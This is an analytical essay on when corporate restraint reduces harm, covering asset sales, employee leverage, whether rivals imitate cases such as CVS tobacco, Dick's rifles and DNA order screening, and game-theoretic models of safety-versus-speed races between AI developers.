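2. Work out what closing would prevent and what it would cost. Suppose a field holds 10 million barrels and a careful buyer offers $50 million for it. At 220 kg per barrel, closing it prevents about 2.2 million tonnes of emissions and gives up $50 million, or roughly $23 a tonne. Closing looks best when R is well below 1, the asset would sell for little, and the company can pay for the clean-up now.

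3. If the business will carry on regardless, compare the company's record with that of the likely buyers. Staying makes sense for a company that controls daily operations and has run them more safely than others do. It also needs a budget and dated targets for the clean-up. Without them, "we would be more responsible than a buyer" is just a reason to keep the profits.

4. If a buyer would do at least as well, or the company can't afford to stay, sell with conditions that survive the sale. Holland (2023) describes principles from the Environmental Defense Fund and the investor group Ceres, under which sellers would require buyers to continue their plans to cut emissions. Money is harder to evade than a promise. In the earlier example, the seller could put the $50 million clean-up cost into a trust before the sale. The honest buyer could then also offer $30 million, and the one planning to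 go bankrupt would lose its advantage. The seller ends up paying $20 million overall, which is what the field was really worth to anyone who meant to clean it up.

5. Sell without conditions only if the buyer has a better record and enough money to meet its obligations, or if the law already makes it insure the full risk. The highest bid is no evidence of either.

Some signs that a sale will only move the harm are visible before the sale is completed. The buyer may have few assets compared with the clean-up bill, the seller may plan to keep buying the plant's output, or the seller may announce the sale as a cut in emissions.

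Other signs take years to appear. Inactive sites may stay as they were, or the new owner may stop publishing figures that the old one published. Where figures exist, a useful comparison is with similar plants that kept their owners. Flaring at Percussion's wells looks unchanged when viewed alone, but poor compared with the rest of the basin. If the plant does get cleaner, the buyer's other plants still need checking, because the buyer may have moved the dirtiest work there.

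## Estimating whether employees will hold a firm back

Some of the people a company needs to run a harmful business will mind the harm it does. The company may have to pay them more or settle for less able staff. Dewatripont and Tirole noted that a careful company can hire these people at lower wages, which offsets part of the cost of its restraint.

Robert Frank reported in *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996) that most of the Cornell students he surveyed wanted considerably more money to write advertisements for Camel cigarettes than for the American Cancer Society. Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak (2005) argued that people who share an organisation's aims need smaller bonuses to work hard. Kjell Arne Brekke and Karine Nyborg (2008) suggested that responsible people also shirk less, so a firm that attracts them with cleaner production may recover the cost through better work.

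The wage a harmful firm has to pay depends on the last person it needs to hire. Suppose an arms maker needs 100 engineers. If 120 qualified engineers don't mind the work, the firm pays the normal wage, however much everyone else dislikes the work. If only 80 don't mind, it must attract 20 who do. If those 20 each want an extra $20,000 and the firm pays all its engineers the same, its wage bill rises by $2 million.

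Similarly, a careful firm can pay less only while enough suitable workers care about its conduct, and its saving on wages shrinks if rivals become careful too and compete for those workers.

### What restraint saves in wages

Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, measured the wage discount with records of Sweden's entire private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people online to rate how environmentally sustainable 95 sectors seemed, then compared pay in the top fifth with pay in the rest. They concentrated on men, because military enlistment tests had recorded their abilities. Workers in the sectors rated most sustainable earned about 8% less than similar workers in the same occupation elsewhere. The gap was 13% in jobs that exist in nearly every sector, and about 5% for people who had worked in both kinds of sector.

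A company with 1,000 staff who would otherwise earn $200,000 each would save $16 million a year by paying them 8% less. If its restraint cost more than that, the wage savings would not cover it. But the 8% is a difference between sectors, and a chemical company that drops one toxic solvent stays in the same sector. Krueger and colleagues also compared firms within the same industry and found that those with the highest environmental ratings paid about 4% less than the others. At that rate, the company would save $8 million a year.

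Even the 4% pay gap may not be entirely due to workers' values. Clean jobs might be more pleasant in other ways, or dirty firms might have more profit to share with their staff. Krueger and colleagues found no sign of shorter hours in sustainable sectors, and pay there did not grow fast enough to close the gap. Firms also paid more in years when bad news damaged their reputation. These checks make it more plausible that workers' values explain the gap, though none is an experiment. *Workers will accept lower pay at environmentally sustainable firms* (Clark, 2023) reported higher estimates, of 9% to 15%, from an earlier stage of the research.

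### Telling job seekers about a firm's conduct

Experiments can separate a firm's conduct from the job's other features. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, recruited workers for short online jobs and told some of them about the employer's social responsibility. On Elance, a site for freelancers, workers who read the message asked for 44% less pay. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where most tasks take a few minutes, the average effect was marginal, but the best workers did not demand the extra pay they otherwise would have.

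Someone choosing a job for an afternoon gives up much less than someone choosing a career, so the 44% is weak evidence about salaries. Burbano also found signs that the Mechanical Turk workers took the message to mean that the employer would treat them fairly. If so, they may have been acting in their own interest, and might not object to a firm that treated its staff well but harmed other people.

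Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up their own data-entry firm and advertised in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 people asked for details. Describing the firm as socially responsible raised the application rate by 24%, compared with 32% for raising the wage from $11 to $15 an hour. The workers attracted by this description were also more productive. Hedblom and colleagues estimate that these workers' output cost about 25% less per unit, enough for a firm with more than 411 of them to profit from a $1 million annual responsibility programme, which is about $2,400 per worker at that size.

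A responsibility programme can also make staff behave worse. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 1,500 people and found that 24% more of them shirked their main duties when the firm introduced such a programme. This fits *moral licensing*, in which people who have done something good feel free to behave badly elsewhere. None of these experiments involved an employer giving up a profitable product, so we can't tell from them whether doing so would motivate staff or make them feel free to shirk.

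Who the workers are also matters. *Polarizing Corporations* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with Brazil's largest job site in which job seekers rated invented vacancies. They had a reason to answer honestly, because the site used their ratings to match them with real jobs. On average, they valued a sign of good environmental, social or governance (ESG) practice as much as an extra 10% of the average wage. Environmental practices had a clear effect on the ratings, but social and governance practices had none.

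Colonnelli and colleagues combined these ratings with wage records and estimated that ESG was worth about 16% of pay to skilled workers and just over 1% to unskilled ones. A later paper from the project, *ESG Is The Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity*, reports that highly educated, white and politically liberal job seekers cared most about ESG. Staff disapproval is therefore a greater threat to a software company than to a meat-packing plant, even if the plant does more harm.

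### Who takes the harmful jobs

Harmful firms seem to pay more. In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) asked people in Switzerland how immoral different industries were and compared the answers with wages. Pay was 7% to 15% higher for each standard deviation of perceived immorality, depending on the industries included and who rated them. Tobacco wholesalers and weapons makers may differ from other employers in many ways, so the researchers also created two labour markets in a laboratory.

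In the first, 240 people competed for work as advisers. In the harmful version, the job was to give a client dishonest advice that was likely to cost UNICEF a donation for treating children with malaria. Wages averaged close to 3 francs per round for honest advice and about 2.60 francs more for the harmful work. Schneider and colleagues had tested beforehand whether participants would lie for money at others' expense. Those who lied in that test offered to do the harmful work 91% of the time, and the rest 62%.

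The second market, with 354 people, made replacement certain. Workers had to spread a false statement about gun violence and move donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association. There were always four jobs, and simulated workers filled any that people refused. Workers could give up some pay to move less money, but the simulated workers never did, so refusing the job could only increase the harm.

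Even so, people who had passed the honesty test offered to work 79% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had failed it, and they asked for more money. In the last five rounds, wages were about 60% higher than for a matching job that helped the gun-safety group. Like George in Williams's example, some people won't do harmful work even when their refusal prevents nothing. But most of those who had passed the test offered to work, and all four jobs got done every time.

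When employees who mind causing harm leave a firm, their replacements may do more damage. Across the harmful and helpful versions of the job, workers who had passed the honesty test gave up pay for the better outcome 40% of the time, compared with 16% for the others. If those rates hold for the harmful job alone, replacing a worker who minds causing harm with one who doesn't increases the harm per job by about 9%.

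However, people hired for the harmful job were 17 percentage points more likely to give up pay to improve the outcome than people hired for the helpful one. They may have found this easier because their wages were higher, or they may have been trying to make up for taking the job.

### Google and Project Maven

In April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

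The staff won because Google needed them and other technology companies would gladly have hired them. The contract's small size also helped, as Google's annual revenue was more than $100 billion. But Palantir and other contractors carried on the work, and the programme grew. The employees changed what Google did, and perhaps delayed the Pentagon a little, but R was close to 1 in the long run. Google removed the rule against weapons from its principles in February 2025.

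To predict whether employees will hold a firm back, one can start by estimating how long the firm would take to replace those who might leave. If 10 of the 40 specialists on a project quit and the firm needs six months to replace them, the project loses a quarter of its capacity for half a year, which delays it by about six weeks. If a rival is only a month behind with a similar product, the public gets such a product only a month later than it otherwise would have, and sooner if the 10 specialists join the rival and speed up its work.

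A firm's own records are better evidence of whether employees will hold it back than its staff's opinions are. They show how many candidates turn down offers, what reasons they give, and whether the firm pays more than its competitors for the same job. If a firm fills every vacancy within weeks at the usual wage, its employees are unlikely to hold it back, whatever they say in surveys.

### Letters and departures at AI companies

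AI companies depend on a small number of researchers whom their rivals would also like to hire, so their staff should have unusual power. That power comes mostly from the risk that people the company can't quickly replace will leave, and much less from wage savings. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees who earn $500,000 each. If they accepted 4% less pay to work for a company that showed restraint, it would save $100 million a year. If holding back a model cost $500 million of profit a month, a year's savings would offset six days of lost profit.

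Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026) reports that around 70 OpenAI employees signed an open letter in February 2026 supporting Anthropic, which had refused to drop two limits on military use of its models. OpenAI took on the military work but announced the same two limits, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told staff he shared. The letter may have made it harder for him to abandon the limits, but the signatories were a small part of the workforce, and there is no evidence that the letter changed the terms.

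That July, a much larger group of 1,386 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the letter was not a staff protest against management. They did not threaten to stop work or ask any company to slow down alone, and they wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down. The letter is good evidence that many insiders would welcome a common limit, which makes it awkward for their employers to lobby against one, but it is poor evidence that they would hold back their own company if there were no such limit.

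An employee who resigns gives up more than one who signs a letter, but resignations can make a firm less cautious where caution is most needed. Jan Leike helped lead an OpenAI team working on how to control very capable AI. He resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI broke up the team, and Leike joined Anthropic. His departure embarrassed OpenAI and strengthened a rival that presents itself as more careful, but it also left OpenAI with one fewer senior person to object.

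### Recruits who explain their choice

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes using hiring to put pressure on rivals (Amodei, 2026). When candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

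This is plausible, because a company that loses several good candidates for the same reason learns how its conduct hurts its hiring. If so, competition for staff can make firms more careful even while competition for customers makes them less so. But Amodei has a stake in believing that his company improves the others. He names no practice that spread this way, and a rival can show interest without changing anything.

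The messages may also be unreliable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good. A rival could check by asking candidates for their reasons before they choose an employer and comparing the answers with the pay each company offered.

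### Automation and share holdings

*Pacing the Frontier* says that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, staff will probably lose much of their leverage. When 300 of 1,000 researchers refuse a project today, the company loses their work until it can replace them. If it could hand that work to its own models, it would only need more computing time. Any wage saving would shrink too. A 4% wage discount that saves a firm $8 million with 1,000 staff would save it $1.6 million with 200.

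Employees' leverage might rise before it falls. While AI models still need supervision, a company may depend heavily on the few people who can tell when the models' work is wrong. Those people could stop a project that once would have taken hundreds of objectors to stop, but only if they are willing to, and the company chooses who gets those jobs.

Shares give employees a reason to oppose restraint. Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 a year and would give up 4% of it, or $16,000, to work for a careful company. She also holds $3 million of her employer's shares. If holding back a product lowered the share price by 5%, she would lose $150,000, more than nine times the pay she would give up each year.

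OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how much power employees can have. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and he was back within days. They had this power because they were hard to replace, acted together and had other jobs available. But they used it to overrule the board, which was meant to be able to restrain the company. Money may have been one motive, since OpenAI had been about to let them sell shares at a price that valued it at about $86 billion, though many also trusted Altman and feared that the company would collapse.

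Fear of losing shares can also silence people who leave. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the demand after journalists revealed it, and he kept the shares. Few people would take that risk. Employees who have already sold their shares have much less to lose by speaking out or resigning, so a company may hear more objections after a share sale.

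## Telling when one firm's restraint has changed an industry

A company that withdraws a harmful product can prevent much more harm if its rivals follow. In the earlier example, a firm's withdrawal of 100 units cut total sales by 37.5. If that withdrawal also raises by 5 percentage points the chance that a rival selling 2,000 units will withdraw, it cuts expected sales by another 37.5 units (0.05 × 2,000 × 0.375, with R still at 0.625).

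A little influence over a large rival can matter as much as a firm's own withdrawal, so companies have a reason to exaggerate their influence. A withdrawal can also discourage restraint, because if the first firm suffers badly, its rivals learn not to try the same thing.

### How one firm can move others

When a firm gives up a harmful product and still does well, competing managers who expected such a move to ruin them may reconsider whether they can afford it, provided their own business is similar enough.

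One firm's restraint can also change what people expect. Customers and reporters start asking why other firms still sell the product, and job candidates may ask too. If rivals raise their standards to keep up, the result is a *race to the top*. The German coupon experiment suggests why this might work, since about a quarter of traders were willing to stay out of the market if enough others did.

A firm whose product rivals can't easily copy doesn't need to persuade them to hold back too, because the buyers it refuses have to go without or find a substitute. A firm can also develop a precaution that large buyers later require from all their suppliers, or that lawmakers make mandatory.

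But a firm that leaves a market also makes it more costly for others to follow. In the Cournot example with M = 120, each of three firms earned $900. After one leaves, the other two earn $1,600 each, so a rival that copies the first firm now gives up $1,600.

### Testing a claim of influence

1. Check whether rivals moved afterwards and gave the first firm as a reason. Companies dislike crediting a competitor, so internal emails and board minutes are better evidence than press statements.
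2. Look for a law or public event that could have moved them all. Firms that faced the same event without the same example, perhaps in another country, make a useful comparison.
3. Find out whether total harm fell by more than it would have anyway, counting every seller and substitute.
4. See whether the change lasted once public attention had moved on.

### CVS and the other pharmacies

When CVS announced in 2014 that it would stop selling tobacco, Walmart said it would not change its policy, according to CBS News' *CVS ends tobacco sales, but rivals aren't following*. Two months after CVS stopped sales, Walgreens and Rite Aid still had no plans to do the same.

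Little had changed in California a decade after CVS stopped selling tobacco. In February 2025, 73% of Walgreens' 540 pharmacies there and 92% of Rite Aid's 350 still had tobacco licences, according to *Ending the Sale of Tobacco in California Pharmacies*, by Gordon, Corelli and colleagues. Raley's, with 56 pharmacies, was the only sizeable chain in the state to have followed CVS. Walmart had licences at fewer than 2% of its Californian pharmacies, but it announced its partial withdrawal from cigarettes only in 2022, so CVS is unlikely to have been the cause.

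CVS's good results after it stopped selling tobacco in 2014 did not show that its rivals could afford to do the same. Convenience Store News' *CVS Still Stands Alone in Quitting Tobacco* reported that CVS's business managing drug benefits for employers and insurers grew by 16% in the quarter when tobacco sales ended. That growth more than made up for the lost cigarette sales. The other chains had no such business. Wahba found in 2019 that Walgreens and Rite Aid badly needed smokers' visits because their sales outside the pharmacy counter were falling.

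Public opinion didn't persuade Walgreens to stop selling tobacco either. In a survey of 571 Walgreens shoppers by the anti-smoking group Truth Initiative (2019), 73% favoured an end to the sales. San Francisco banned tobacco sales in pharmacies in 2008, before CVS stopped selling tobacco, so CVS's decision didn't start such laws. It may have made later ones easier to pass, but there is no good evidence of that.

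Polinski and colleagues estimated that cigarette purchases fell by 1%, which is hard to reconcile with their count of 95 million fewer packs over the eight months. If both were right, smokers in the 13 states would normally have bought 9.5 billion packs in that time, roughly the total for the entire country. The pack count also looks too high. At $6 a pack, CVS's $2 billion of annual tobacco sales would be about 220 million packs in eight months. Even if CVS had made all those sales in the 13 states, a fall of 95 million would mean that smokers didn't replace 43% of those packs by buying elsewhere, when the household data suggest something closer to 12%.

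In *Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior*, Ali and colleagues (2020) found that over two years, the rate at which smokers tried to quit rose by 2.21% in counties with the most CVS stores, compared with counties that had none. They found no clear effect in rural areas and no change in the balance between daily and occasional smoking.

### Dick's Sporting Goods and rifles

On 28 February 2018, two weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, Dick's said it would stop selling assault-style rifles, which are semi-automatic weapons modelled on military ones. It also raised its minimum age for buying any gun to 21. Walmart, the country's largest gun seller, raised its minimum age to 21 later that day (Wahba, 2018, *Walmart Raises Age to Buy Firearms to 21 Following Florida School Shooting*). The grocery chain Kroger and the outdoor retailer L.L. Bean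 raised theirs to 21 the next day.

The shooting could explain all four decisions, although they look like rapid imitation. Walmart said it had reviewed its policy "in light of recent events", according to Supermarket News' *Kroger, Walmart revise policy on gun sales*, and Kroger gave a similar reason. Dick's may have affected the timing, since no retailer wanted to be the last to respond.

The other retailers mostly copied the cheaper half of Dick's policy. Walmart had already dropped assault-style rifles in August 2015, citing weak demand (24/7 Wall St., *Dick's Sporting Goods to Halt Sales of All Assault-Style Rifles*, 2018). Kroger stopped selling them in Alaska, and a spokeswoman said it had made that decision on the day of Dick's announcement. This is the best candidate for real imitation, but it is a small one, since only 43 Kroger-owned stores sold guns at all (Donnelly, *Kroger,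 Walmart, and Dick's Changed How They Sell Guns*, 2018).

Dick's lost about $300 million in sales in 2018 as customers left for Cabela's, Bass Pro and local dealers, according to *How Dick's sporting goods is building a post-gun future* (Wahba, 2019). Some were angry about the policy and took all their business elsewhere. Dick's promised that nobody else would get to sell its leftover rifles, which prevented leakage of that stock. But the United States had roughly 64,000 licensed gun stores (Frankel, Bhattarai and Siegel, Washington Post), so R for new rifles was probably close to 1.

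Dick's kept its restrictions, and by October 2019 it had removed all guns from 125 of its 727 main stores. Florida's legislature did more than Dick's to change other sellers' conduct in the state when it raised the minimum age for all gun purchases to 21 in March 2018, also in response to the shooting.

### Drugs for executions

Drug makers that refuse to supply American executions have an advantage over shops, because prisons can't easily find another source. In January 2011 Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, gave up the drug. It had planned to produce it in Italy, but the authorities there wanted a guarantee that none would be used in executions. States switched to pentobarbital, but that July its supplier, the Danish company Lundbeck, told distributors not to sell it to prisons in states that carried out executions. By the time Pfizer tightened its controls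 in May 2016, more than 20 drug companies had already restricted such sales.

The companies acted one after another, but governments and campaigners were pressing all of them. Britain restricted exports of thiopental in November 2010, before Hospira's announcement, and the European Union put controls on both drugs in December 2011. Hospira's example may have mattered much less than those rules.

Executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016, but they had been falling since a peak of 98 in 1999, partly because courts were passing fewer death sentences. South Carolina is a clearer case. It executed nobody between May 2011 and September 2024, and officials blamed the lack of drugs. In 2023 the state made its suppliers' identities secret, and it obtained pentobarbital within months.

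Other states bought from small pharmacies that mix drugs to order, or turned to the sedative midazolam, and Alabama began using nitrogen gas in January 2024. Some substitutes may have caused more suffering. Clayton Lockett took 43 minutes to die when Oklahoma used midazolam on him in 2014. In 2025 the United States carried out more than 40 executions, about as many as in 2010. The refusals delayed executions in some states for years, which opponents of the death penalty would count as a benefit, but states eventually found ways around them.

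### Facial recognition for police

IBM told Congress on 8 June 2020 that it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition software. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its own software, Rekognition. Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

IBM probably affected when its rivals acted more than whether they did. The three companies made their announcements within four days, which suggests that IBM prompted the other two. But the protests that followed a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd on 25 May had put all three under pressure over their dealings with the police. Researchers had also been publishing evidence since 2018 that facial recognition software made more mistakes with darker-skinned women.

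The police did not depend on any of the three companies. Microsoft said it had not been selling them the technology. Specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI kept selling it, and in 2023 Clearview said that American police had run nearly a million searches on its system. There is no sign that total use fell.

Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. IBM's restraint was narrower than it had sounded. In 2023 it won a British government contract worth about £55 million for a biometric system that included facial matching for the police and immigration services. IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 promise.

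### Screening orders for DNA

Scientists can order custom-made DNA from a company, and a malicious buyer could order part of a dangerous virus. Careful companies therefore compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. In 2009, five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening procedure. The consortium now has 36 members with about 80% of the world market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

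Here, restraint did spread and last. One reason is that joining makes screening easier. According to *Screening State of Play*, members share a database of worrying sequences and a system for reporting suspicious orders, so a newcomer doesn't have to build its own. The prospect of regulation may also explain some of the imitation. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* notes that the industry began exploring screening partly to make sure that any government requirements would be sensible.

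It is harder to tell whether the danger has fallen. Nobody can count the attacks that screening prevented, and the 80% market share overstates the protection because a malicious buyer needs only one company willing to fill the order. R for a refused order could therefore be close to 1 even if only a few small firms don't screen. Screening can also fail. With the FBI's approval, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers in 2023, and 36 of them sent the DNA.

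Competition penalises careful firms much as Baumol predicted. They have to pay experts to examine flagged orders, and *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (2024) points out that this cost becomes a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper to make. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, warns that providers that skip screening may win the order (*It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). He has an interest in a law that would burden his competitors, but this also helps explain how voluntary restraint can lead to regulation, since a firm that already pays for screening gains from a rule that makes everyone else pay too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists industry support among the reasons for recent political progress, along with national security concerns and biosecurity incidents.

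In April 2024 the American government told researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. It ordered a revision of this policy in May 2025 and issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers to these researchers will have to verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. A federal agency will test the suppliers' screening, which until now they had largely vouched for themselves. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

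The US rules on synthetic DNA do not cover privately funded buyers, so companies that serve only them still have little reason to pay for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects in a Chinese news report that the rules also omit older machines that already make DNA in laboratories (王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). About 34% of the world's DNA providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to all sales in the American market.

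There are better measures of success than market share. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of all providers, large or small, to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

### Restraint that others did not copy

Companies rarely advertise restraint that they later abandoned, so the well-known cases make imitation look more common than it is. Dick's first stopped selling assault-style rifles after the Sandy Hook school shooting in December 2012, and faced a backlash from gun owners. HuffPost found that by August 2013 the company's new Field & Stream store in Pennsylvania was selling AR-15s, although the main Dick's stores still did not. In 2018 the company extended the ban to Field & Stream, and its chief executive called the decision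 permanent.

The gun maker Smith & Wesson fared worse. In March 2000 it agreed with the Clinton administration to fit safety locks and police its dealers more strictly, partly to escape lawsuits. No other large manufacturer joined it, and gun owners organised a boycott. Its British owner, which had paid about $112 million for it in 1987, sold it in 2001 for $15 million to a buyer that also took on its debts. The agreement soon had no practical effect, and any rival that had considered signing now had a good reason not to.

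Axon, which makes police body cameras, said in 2019 that it would follow its ethics board's advice and not add facial recognition to them. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with facial recognition.

Careful firms can also disappear through takeovers, even if they have done nothing wrong. Most independent American pharmacies had stopped selling tobacco by the 1990s, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Your Drug Store and Cancer Center*, but chains such as CVS and Walgreens have since bought most of them. This resembles Hart and Zingales's account of how a takeover ends restraint. It also means that some of the tobacco sales CVS gave up in 2014 may have been sales that independent pharmacists had given up long before.

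### What separates the cases

None of the five main cases clearly passes all four tests. DNA screening comes closest, and the drug makers had the largest effect on supply while it lasted. A few differences between the cases seem to matter, but a handful of famous cases can only suggest what to investigate.

The clearest sign of whether one firm's restraint will spread is how much it would cost rivals to follow. Screening adds some expense to each order at a DNA synthesis company, but the company keeps nearly all its customers. If Walgreens had followed CVS in ending tobacco sales, it would have lost visits from smokers who also bought other things. The several retailers that followed Dick's within two days copied its higher minimum age for buying guns and kept most of their gun business.

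The cost of restraint depends partly on buyers' attitudes. Most scientists who order synthetic DNA have no reason to object to a security check if the order still arrives quickly, but Smith & Wesson's customers saw its restraint as a betrayal. When a firm's customers want the harmful product, its rivals are likely to see an opportunity if it withdraws.

Scarcity can make restraint effective even if competitors' attitudes don't change, but it also gives buyers a reason to look for substitutes. South Carolina took 13 years to get around the drug makers' restrictions, whereas the police had other facial recognition suppliers from the day the restraint began.

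It also helps if the restraint is a procedure that other firms can adopt and outsiders can check. A funding agency can require its grantees to buy from companies that screen DNA orders. IBM's promise would be much harder to write into a contract, because IBM and its critics disagreed about what it covered.

A firm that hopes to be copied can publish what its restraint cost, give away its method and lobby for a rule that binds its rivals. The cost figures are the most likely to persuade a competitor, and they should include lost sales of other products. Dick's, for example, found that hunters who came for guns had also been buying many other products.

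## Modelling a race between AI developers

When a shop stops selling cigarettes, the effect depends mainly on how many its rivals sell instead. An AI race raises two further problems. The first company to build a very capable system may gain a large and lasting advantage, for instance because the system helps it build the next one. And a serious accident could harm everyone, including the company's rivals. The effect of one developer's restraint therefore depends on how careful the winner is and how soon someone wins.

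### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

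A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team could overtake by cutting its safety, but it would then win with a more dangerous AI. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e) × s, where s is the leader's safety level. It therefore won't cut its own safety below that figure. The difference between the two safety levels is e × s, and the leader stays in front as long as this is no larger than its lead. The leader's safety level is therefore

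s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of a disaster is 60%. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety below 0.2, but it can expect a payoff of 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4) from losing. If e is 1, it expects nothing from losing and would drop every precaution to win, so the leader cuts its safety to 0.2, and the chance of a disaster rises to 80%.

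Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a leader that commits itself to being more careful than this, but their rules imply that a little more restraint can make a disaster more likely, while a lot more can make it less likely. With e = 0.5, suppose the leader raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.5. The second team, which is less capable, can now win, but only with a safety level just under 0.3, so the chance of a disaster rises to about 70%. If the leader instead commits to total safety, the second team can win without giving up as much safety. Its level can be just under 0.8, and the chance of a disaster falls to about 20%.

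### More teams and more information

The model gives different answers depending on how many teams there are and what they know. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. A higher μ means that skill counts for more in the race and skipping precautions for less. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when e is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
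|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. If teams know everyone's capabilities, this is because a larger field tends to have a smaller gap between the top two. If they know no one's capabilities, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team's own carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins, so each extra competitor gives the team less reason to worry about that risk, while cutting corners improves its chances as much as before.

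The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams than with two.

Information also tends to increase the danger. Teams that know nothing are the safest, since none knows that it is weak or has a rival close behind. When everyone's capabilities are public, a close rival is enough to make the leader careless, and close rivals are more common than races in which every team is weak. At lower enmity, however, public information can be safer than private. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the chance of a disaster is 67% with public information and 78% with private.

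### Luck and lagging rivals

In this model the developer with the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added a parameter, m, that sets how much a higher score improves the chance of winning. A developer whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 77% when m is 6. When luck matters more, developers gain less by cutting corners, so races are usually safer.

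Luck also changes how information affects risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. Rivals who learn that they are close still cut corners, but those who learn that they are far apart compete less, and in less decisive races the second effect is stronger.

A close race can be less dangerous than one with a clear leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modelled states that can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the laggard doesn't use a risky version unless it catches up. A more capable laggard that badly wants to win will use one while still behind, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. Stafford and his co-authors also found that making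 a technology safer can tempt states to use riskier versions, which may cancel the benefit.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models which habits spread when developers copy whoever is doing best. In one of its cases, careless developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. In a short race for a large prize, developers as a group do better by being careful if that risk is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But careful habits spread only if it is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%, because a careless developer that avoids a setback takes the whole prize from a careful one.

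When the risk is between 33% and 78%, developers become careless even though they would all do better if they were careful. Below 33%, developers as a group gain more from carelessness, but this doesn't count harm to anyone else. In a long race, the income earned along the way matters more than the final prize, and care can spread at lower risk.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested a similar race on volunteers. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback. The two preregistered hypotheses concerned the effects of raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% and of players' general attitude to risk. Neither factor made a clear difference to how often players chose the unsafe move.

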